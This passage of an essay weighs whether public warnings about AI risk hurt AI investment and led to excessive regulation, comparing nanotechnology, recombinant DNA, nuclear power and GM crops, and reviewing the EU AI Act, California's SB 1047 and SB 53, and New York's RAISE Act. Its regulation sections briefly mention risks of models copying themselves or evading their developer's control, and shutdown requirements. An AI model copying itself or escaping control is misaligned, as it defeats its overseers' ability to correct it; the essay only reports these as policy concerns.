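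Lighthill's survey offers a little more support for that second theory. Respected scientists had written to him about "machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by the year 2000", and he took this as a reason to compare the field's earlier predictions with its results. A risk warning usually contains a similar forecast. One of the many people Lighthill thanked was the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 that a machine much smarter than people would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Lighthill did not name the scientists who wrote to him, so it is unclear whether Good was one of them. Lighthill quoted the forecasts because they seemed unrealistic, and he did not discuss whether such machines would be dangerous.

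Feigenbaum's campaign is the best evidence that a frightening forecast can raise expectations. He told politicians that a technology would soon be so powerful that the first country to build it would dominate computing. They funded it, and some of the results disappointed them. Risk warnings could raise hopes in the same way if investors remember the power and forget the danger. The comparison is limited, though, because Feigenbaum, unlike Hawking, was asking for money to build expert systems and said they were nearly ready.

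In the 2010s, investors also had better reasons than risk warnings to believe in AI. The new boom began around 2012, when deep learning became much better than older methods at recognizing images and speech, and companies soon used it in products with millions of customers. Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $400 million, several months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Later warnings could not have caused that purchase, though they could have raised expectations afterwards.

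### Investment since 2015

Atkinson predicted in 2015 that continued warnings could end all funding for AI except money for controlling it, but nearly the opposite happened. The Future of Life Institute used Musk's $10 million to start a grant program, which awarded about $7 million to 37 projects in July 2015. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centers and chips for AI. In early 2026, they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year.

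Private investment in AI fell by 26.7% worldwide in 2022, the first annual fall in a decade, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field. It fell slightly again in 2023, then grew by 44.5% in 2024, when American companies received $109.1 billion. The 2022 decline coincided with rising interest rates and a general decline in venture capital. It also came before the largest wave of risk warnings, which came in the spring of 2023, after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023.

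Government funding is a better test of Atkinson's argument because he worried mainly about legislators. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Its nondefense AI spending reached $1.7 billion in 2022, about three times the 2018 figure. The 2015 and 2022 totals aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of programs, but they show no sign of legislators abandoning AI.

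In 2025 American researchers feared losing public funding. Willett and Hoffmann (2025), in *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, put annual federal spending on AI research at "well under $4 billion" and warned that cuts to the National Science Foundation and other agencies would do lasting damage. The cuts they described extended across science, including medical research, and they did not attribute them to fear of AI. They argued for more money because foreign competitors were catching up, a case similar to Feigenbaum's.

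These figures don't prove that warnings didn't reduce investment. Suppose investment grew tenfold but would have grown twelvefold if nobody had mentioned extinction. The annual totals would still rise, but the field would end up with a sixth less than it could have had. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that warnings scare off investment, which could be true even while the total rises.

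To find such a loss, researchers would need to look for projects that investors dropped because of the warnings, or compare investors who had heard the warnings with similar investors who had not. Stock prices provide a rough check. On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same day, Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Investors were reacting mainly to the company's unusually high sales forecast from the week before, so the statement could still have had some effect, but the rise suggests that any such effect was small compared with that of the forecast.

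### Did the warnings bring money in?

Warnings may even have increased investment in AI by persuading worried people to build it themselves. OpenAI is the clearest example. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men and several others announced OpenAI that December, saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

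Altman's email is better evidence than the announcement because he wrote it privately, before there was a company to promote. But he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger.

The $1 billion that Russell and Tegmark cited as a sign of the field's health was a commitment to OpenAI, whose founders said at the time that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later reported that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. So the warnings' direct contribution was much smaller than $1 billion, though their indirect contribution may have been enormous, since OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and in March 2025 announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

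DeepMind had a similar start. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis approached the investor Peter Thiel around the time of a 2010 conference organized by the institute now called MIRI, which existed largely because of concern about superintelligence. Thiel's fund became an early backer. Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not to make money.

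Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They have said they expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution and were not confident it would go well. They thought a company concerned with safety needed to work on the most capable systems to study them.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the earliest people to warn about AI risk, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing him, because Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop, but the specific claims fit what is known about both companies.

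Founders have a reason to tell the story this way, since a company that says it builds a dangerous technology reluctantly, to keep it out of worse hands, sounds more admirable than one that simply wants to make money. It is also hard to know what they would have done without the warnings. Hassabis had wanted to build general AI for years, and Google was investing heavily in deep learning before OpenAI existed. Even so, the founders' statements are much more direct evidence that warnings attracted money and talent than anything Etzioni or Atkinson offered for the opposite effect. If the founders are right, the warnings sped up AI research, which the people who issued them might regret.

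### The bubble debate

In 2025, fears of another winter returned as fears of a financial bubble. In August, Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, although he also thought AI was extremely important. In October, the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices had grown, partly because AI companies' valuations looked stretched. Critics also pointed to the debt behind new data centers and to circular deals. In September, for example, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys large numbers of its chips.

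These arguments are about prices, debts and future profits, and most people who make them do not mention risk warnings. Some critics of AI companies do see a connection. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats promises of an AI paradise and warnings of an AI apocalypse as forms of the same hype, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. This view is close to the fear that some researchers had in 2015, but Bender and Hanna want less money to go into AI, while Etzioni wanted to protect its funding.

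Warnings may have helped persuade some investors that AI will become very powerful. The high valuations of companies such as OpenAI make most sense if AI becomes much more capable than it was in 2025, which people who warn about superintelligence also expect. But investors could get the same belief from the companies' own forecasts or from watching the systems improve. AI has continued to improve quickly, so the belief also looks less like hype than it did in 2015.

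An AI crash could still happen. Investors in railways in the 1840s and in internet companies in the 1990s lost fortunes on technologies that worked, because they had paid too much or built too early. Internet use kept growing after the crash of 2000. An AI crash of that kind would differ from the bust of the late 1980s, when customers gave up on the products. Anyone who blamed it on risk warnings would have to show that investors had relied on those warnings when deciding what to pay. AI companies' sales forecasts and borrowing plans would be a more obvious place to look first for the cause.

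## Did public fear harm research in other fields?

Public fear has sometimes held a technology back, though usually along with other causes. Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe are the clearest example, and nuclear power in the United States is a more doubtful one. Nanotechnology and genetic engineering grew quickly despite alarming warnings from people who wanted the research to continue. Fear was prominent in all four cases, so they are better evidence of its effects than the AI winters.

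### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected enormous benefits but also warned that runaway copying could threaten life on Earth, a scenario he called "grey goo". Drexler recalled in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he had feared the public would be too enamored of the benefits to consider the dangers.

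In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in Wired magazine and urged a moratorium on research. The timing was awkward for researchers because Congress was considering the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a plan to greatly increase federal funding. At a Senate hearing that May, one senator brought up the "hysteria and fear" surrounding GM food.

Congress nonetheless approved $465 million that fall, 72% more than the year before. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian Patrick McCray (2005) found no direct evidence that Joy's article had influenced the debate. Skeptical legislators mostly asked whether the agencies could manage so much money. Supporters promised a new industrial revolution and warned that Japan and Europe might achieve it first, much as Feigenbaum had done for expert systems. By McCray's count, federal funding grew by about 850%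 in just over five years.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had lobbied Congress for the initiative. He thought that speculation about nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it, and that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. The journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced the two men's exchange of letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

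Smalley had argued that a machine for placing atoms would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms. In an exchange that changed neither man's mind, Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would hold reactive molecules in the right positions to bond. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Enzymes can guide a reaction, but they need water, and he didn't see how a machine that depended on water could make steel or silicon.

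Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 students near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half of the essays assumed that self-replicating "nanobots" were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. Their worry was probably real, but it doesn't seem to have put students off the subject, since hundreds had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek".

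Drexler thought Smalley had the effects backwards. He said he had always argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous research essential, and that calming people with false claims of impossibility would expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". Two days after the letters came out, President Bush signed a law authorizing another $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Russell and Atkinson had much the same dispute about AI 12 years later.

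Drexler's own research lost out. An earlier version of the 2003 law had called for a study of whether his approach, which he now called molecular manufacturing, was feasible. According to The New Atlantis (2004), which was sympathetic to Drexler, a trade group called the NanoBusiness Alliance asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. The New Atlantis later reported that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's approach, not even for exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006.

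In the abstract of another article (*Nanotechnology*, 2004), Drexler accused the leaders of the funding coalition of excluding his vision partly because they feared that public concern would interfere with their funding. Smalley's remarks about public support fit that account. But many scientists thought Drexler was wrong, and one critic was already calling his ideas "nanoreligion" in 1991, when there was no large federal budget to protect. The frightening image of grey goo may also have hurt him among scientists. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, describes it as a major obstacle to many of them taking his proposal seriously.

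Fear probably harmed one line of research, but mainly through scientists and lobbyists who were trying to prevent a backlash. Seth Baum drew a parallel with nanotechnology when he asked whether AI researchers might express skepticism to protect their field.

### The backlash that nanotechnologists expected

The public remained calm about nanotechnology. In annual American surveys from 2006 to 2009, between 37% and 49% of respondents had heard nothing about it. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, also found that people with an opinion mostly expected more benefit than harm. In one experiment he reviewed, descriptions that mentioned only risks or only benefits did change people's views. Warnings could therefore affect people who heard them, but few people were hearing much about nanotechnology.

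Many nanotechnology insiders had expected *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about a murderous swarm of nanobots, to cause an outcry. *The larger world of nano*, by the historian Cyrus Mody (2008), cites a survey in which people who knew the book had more positive views of nanotechnology than others. Readers of techno-thrillers may already have liked technology, so the survey doesn't show that the novel reassured anyone, but it is hard to reconcile with an outcry.

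Scientists also misjudged what people were worried about. In a 2007 survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanoscientists, 38% of the public but only 6% of the scientists expected nanotechnology to cost American jobs. New health problems worried 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public. Arie Rip, who studies science and society, called insiders' exaggerated worry about public fear "nanophobia-phobia". The physicist Richard Jones summarized Rip's view in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*.

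By 2004 Drexler considered grey goo an obsolete distraction, because nobody would need self-replicating machines for manufacturing. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the risks, but he wished he had picked a less catchy name. His warning had frightened nanotechnology researchers, but their field kept its funding. US federal funding since 2001 totals nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget*.

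### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a harmless microbe might acquire genes for a toxin, cancer or antibiotic resistance and then infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had assessed the danger. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many colleagues were dismayed but everyone complied.

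In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and government officials met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Reporters attended too, whereas none attended the Puerto Rico meeting on AI 40 years later. Despite objections from some prominent participants, the group decided that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required secure laboratories and biological safeguards for others.

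The public was frightened as well. Berg and Singer blamed a stream of "what ifs" from commentators and the popularity of *The Andromeda Strain*, an earlier Crichton thriller about a deadly microbe. Some scientists feared that the debate itself would bring crippling restrictions or even a ban on their research, a fear similar to Etzioni and Atkinson's about AI. Congress never passed a restrictive national law. The guidelines became looser as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching some of them.

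Berg and Singer concluded that scientists had benefited in the long run from their "forthrightness and prudent actions". They were judging their own work, since Berg was first author on the 1974 appeal and Singer had co-written an earlier warning. But the main facts support their conclusion. After millions of experiments, they knew of no documented public health hazard from the technology.

The warning was therefore largely a false alarm, the kind that Brooks and Kaplan thought would do damage, yet the field flourished. The warning led to a pause of about seven months for some experiments and then several years of tight rules. Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer attributed this to unexpected technical difficulties. They did complain that regulators continued to set stricter requirements for plants with precise, known genetic changes than for conventionally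 bred plants with unknown ones.

Factors other than the scientists' candor may also explain the good outcome. Laboratories could test the feared dangers fairly quickly, which gave regulators grounds to relax the rules. There was also money to be made. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces the safety concerns and the early commercial interest to the same experiment.

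### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power, including local residents, environmental groups and some scientists, warned about radiation from accidents and waste, and about ordinary environmental damage. In the United States, construction of nuclear plants slowed drastically in the 1970s, and people often cite this to show that fear can ruin a technology. Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* blames exaggerated safety concerns that oil companies encouraged, but the history is more complicated than that.

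The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cannot have started the slowdown in reactor construction. Orders for new reactors had already fallen to a very low level, according to Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power*. Medill on the Hill's *Another chance for nuclear power* (2016) notes that the last construction permit for decades was issued in 1978.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, mostly blames regulation. In 1971, a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants, and the commission suspended licensing for 18 months while it wrote new rules. A separate safety regulator replaced it in 1975, and by Reason's account construction times then lengthened from 4 years to 14. Fear of radiation was probably one reason for the stricter oversight, but the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling applied to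 every federal agency.

Other costs were rising too. For the early 1970s, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* lists more expensive equipment, materials and labor, as well as licensing delays caused partly by the variety of designs manufacturers offered. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, a later article in the series, repeats the commission's observation that all kinds of power plants were becoming more expensive. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities canceled plants they no longer expected to need.

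American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. The cost per kilowatt rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after Three Mile Island. France, the most useful comparison, built one standard design repeatedly, and its construction record stayed remarkably consistent. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip examined 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less steeply outside the United States. Two of the three worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, but their data cover 58% of all reactors ever built.

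The French also knew about Three Mile Island, so fear of accidents does not by itself make reactors unaffordable. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the version of the article on the website of AEI, a Washington think tank, Pielke calls the American cost increase "a policy choice". The comparison with France suggests that the increase was avoidable, but it doesn't show how much of the policy came from fear, or how much of the extra money paid for worthwhile safety improvements.

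The accident still led to new safety requirements, which made unfinished plants more expensive, and the later disaster at Chernobyl turned several European countries against nuclear power. But American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, as plants approved before 1977 came into use. Regulators finally approved new reactors in 2012, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but the project soon ran into delays and rising costs, as earlier projects had. By 2016 it was three years late, and its expected cost had risen from $14 billion to as much as $21 billion.

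### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996, and GM varieties now make up more than 90% of the country's corn and soybeans. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. Critics on both continents had warned about possible harm to health and the environment, so the warnings alone cannot explain the difference.

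Mody, drawing on historical and sociological studies, argues that European opposition had less to do with toxicity than nanotechnologists assumed. People were uneasy about globalization and unaccountable companies. They expected corporations to benefit, as the House of Lords committee also noted, and consumers and the environment to bear the risks. They had also stopped trusting official reassurances about food after the mad cow disease scandal of 1996. Mody also cites the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, but it came too late to have started the resistance.

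The lack of a visible benefit mattered, but it can't explain the difference between the continents either. The main early crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers everywhere but gave American shoppers no more reason to want them than European shoppers had. Distrust after the mad cow scandal is a better explanation, because American GM soybeans first arrived in Europe that same year. Benefit is more useful for explaining why Europeans who rejected GM food accepted insulin from genetically modified bacteria.

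The case does show that hostility can drive research away. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe, citing a lack of acceptance there. Nanotechnologists took GM crops as a warning for their own field. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress that nanotechnology had to avoid going from "wow" to "yuck" as GM crops had. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports that Rip disputed this account, arguing that there had been critical debate about genetic engineering from the beginning, so the public had not suddenly changed its mind.

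### What separates the cases

| Case | First prominent warning | Accident | Benefit people could see | What slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Drexler, a supporter of the technology | None on the feared scale | Mostly promised | Drexler's own approach |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in the field | None documented | New medicines, from the 1980s | Some experiments, for several years |
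| Nuclear power in the US | Scientists and outside critics | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Electricity, which other plants also supplied | New construction, mostly before the accident |
| GM crops in Europe | Scientists, about the underlying method | None, but a scandal over beef | Little for shoppers | Approvals, planting and some research |

A backlash could happen without an accident, as it did when Europeans turned against GM crops. Accidents also didn't always stop a technology. France, for example, kept building nuclear reactors after the Three Mile Island accident.

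Being the first to warn of the risks seems to have helped the biologists, who had a say in the rules and could argue for relaxing them later. But it did not protect their field permanently. GM crops are made with the same recombinant DNA methods that scientists had warned about in 1974, and twenty years of openness did not make Europeans trust the companies that sold the seeds. Trust in whoever controls a technology may matter more than who first warned about it.

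Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to AI in 2015. Smalley could disown assemblers without giving up anything he was trying to build, and AI researchers who worked on narrow tasks could do the same with superintelligence. But disowning superintelligence became much harder once the leading AI companies made general AI their stated goal.

Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, and people tend to choose the one that suits their argument. *Narratives for Nanotech* asks why anyone should pick one story from the past over another. Even people who pick the same story can disagree about its lesson, as Ng and Russell do about nuclear power.

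## Did risk warnings lead to regulation, and was it excessive?

Risk warnings led to some laws, but only after most of a decade, and the laws were fairly mild. Before 2023, legislators wrote almost no binding rules about AI escaping human control. After a second wave of warnings that year, the European Union, California and New York imposed duties on companies that develop the most capable models. Most of these duties involve testing, publishing and reporting, and California's governor vetoed the strictest bill. The evidence on costs is thin, and the best of it concerns rules written for other purposes.

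### Eight years with few rules

Musk's appeal to the governors in 2017 did not lead to an AI regulator, but lawmakers had noticed the warnings. In February 2017 the European Parliament acknowledged in a non-binding resolution on robotics that AI could eventually surpass human intellectual capacity. The next year California's legislature gave a similarly non-binding endorsement to the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 aims from the Future of Life Institute that included planning for catastrophic risks.

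Lawmakers passed the binding rules of those years in response to other complaints. The EU's privacy law of 2016 restricted fully automated decisions about people. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell job applicants if software would analyze their video interviews, and San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition.

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. The Commission proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placing strict duties on systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Even if the rules for hiring software are excessive, Musk's and Hawking's warnings can't reasonably be blamed for them. The years without rules for general-purpose models don't prove that the warnings had no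 effect, though, because people may not have found them believable until they saw a product like ChatGPT.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The 2015 letter had not called for any laws, but this one called for a new regulator, outside audits, liability for harm and tracking of large computing facilities. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

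On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It proposed no particular policy. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who had just left Google.

Governments responded within months, mostly by seeking promises from companies and creating new institutions. In July the White House persuaded seven companies to commit to safety testing, and in November Britain held an international summit and announced an institute to test models. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that the vast majority of efforts described as safety have been voluntary and led by industry.

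President Biden went further in an executive order that October. It required companies to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any model was known to have used. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The order can't be credited entirely to the letters, because Biden's aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

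### Europe's duties for the largest models

The link between the warnings and regulation is easier to document in Europe. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act answered the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules tailored to powerful general-purpose models. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the extinction statement aloud in her annual address. Negotiators agreed on the final law that December. But European governments had begun discussing general-purpose models in 2022, before the letter and the statement, and ChatGPT would probably have led to some rules for them anyway.

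The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks listed in the preamble include models helping people develop chemical and biological weapons, models copying themselves, and problems of human control. They also include discrimination and disinformation, so even this part of the law is not only about catastrophe. Developers of nearly all general-purpose models have separate duties on copyright and documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

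France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct because they worried about European startups, including France's Mistral. The compromise left most startups outside the strictest tier.

### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047 came directly from the warnings about AI risk, since the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons, and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have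 sued developers who didn't comply. Apart from the safety rules, the bill's main provision was a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

Several well-known researchers objected to the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labeled photographs, ImageNet, helped start the deep learning boom, wrote in Fortune that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She thought the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which university researchers depend on. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

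Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that nobody can build a motor that is impossible to misuse. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed and predicted that holding developers liable for misuse would stop them from building the technology.

Wiener replied that small companies could not reach the $100 million threshold. He also amended the bill in response to the objections, so that developers would not have to be able to shut down copies that had left their control, and anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model would not count as its developer. This resolved much of Li's complaint about the shutdown requirement, but a company that released a very large open-source model could still have been liable if it had not taken reasonable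 care. If Meta had stopped releasing such models as a result, small firms would have lost a source of models they relied on, even though the bill did not cover them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In the previous 30 days he had signed 17 other generative AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and training data. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Most of these regulations did not depend on lawmakers fearing extinction.

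Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a study of how to regulate the largest models. Their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure by companies about safety, outside checks, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They don't need a license, and the law leaves out SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care. Li's involvement suggests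 that she objected more to strict liability and the burden on open-source models than to regulating catastrophic risk at all.

### New York and the fight over preemption

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, argued that it would counter companies' incentives to release dangerous models, according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, which also described an industry campaign to kill the bill.

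Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December only after legislators agreed to make it more like SB 53. They dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Transformer, a news site about AI, wrote that Hochul "guts the RAISE Act". The law still requires safety plans, and incidents must be reported within 72 hours.

By then, official policy in Washington reflected the fear of overregulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December Trump issued an executive order against those laws. The order cited concern that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies and slow innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It also called for officials to draft a proposal for a national law that would override (preempt) state laws on the same subject.

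The White House published that proposal, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. States could keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI. One of its 27 main recommendations is that national security agencies understand the capabilities of the most advanced models well enough to plan for "potential concerns". The others cover subjects such as children's privacy, electricity bills, copyright and free speech.

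If Congress adopted this plan, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be among the first laws overridden, because they regulate developers. Laws against other harms would be more likely to remain in force.

States, meanwhile, were increasingly regulating AI, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a compromise that would override state laws for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

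In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. He said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" without undermining innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills passed committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

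| Measure | Provisions on catastrophic risk | Provisions on other harms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Banned uses, rules for hiring and credit, copyright | In force since 2024, applying in stages |
| SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown, audits, liability | Few; also a public computing cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Few; also whistleblower protection | In effect since January 2026 |
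| RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | Few | Signed in 2025 after lawmakers weakened it |
| White House proposal | Government study of advanced models | Children, fraud, electricity costs, copyright | A proposal to Congress |

### The charge that companies were stoking fear

In 2015 Atkinson accused Musk and Hawking of unintentionally hurting AI. By late 2023 some researchers were accusing AI companies of spreading fear on purpose. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were promoting the fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes rules for its own benefit.

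Etzioni and Atkinson expected fear of AI to reduce funding for the whole field. If Ng and LeCun were right, the rules would instead help the largest companies and hurt their smaller rivals. Someone who believed both claims would have to explain why companies would spread a fear that drives away their own investors.

The charge is plausible because the cost of following rules doesn't grow in proportion to a company's size. A safety team that costs $5 million a year takes 10% of revenue at a company that brings in $50 million, but 0.05% at one that brings in $10 billion. Altman had also asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is a well-known way to keep competitors out. The AI Now Institute (2025) raised a related suspicion when it asked whose interests talk about artificial general intelligence served.

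Hinton replied that the theory didn't fit his own case, because he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Bengio and Russell did not run AI companies, though that doesn't show that Altman was sincere.

The companies' responses to actual bills also count against the simplest version of the charge, that they wanted strict rules to crush their rivals. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Bores. A company that wanted strict rules for that purpose would probably have supported at least one of these measures. OpenAI may still have wanted only a license of its own design.

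Anthropic is more open to the charge of regulatory capture. It said that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that it also gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a political fundraising operation for AI safety. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Anthropic spent a record $1.01 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta spent $5.8 million.

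Those laws mostly bind Anthropic and its large competitors, since they exempt small developers from the main duties. Supporting the laws could still help Anthropic if they burdened its rivals more or made customers trust Anthropic more. The accusers also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for a company that released open-source models, Ng invested in AI startups, and Li had started a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought SB 1047.

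### What is known about the costs

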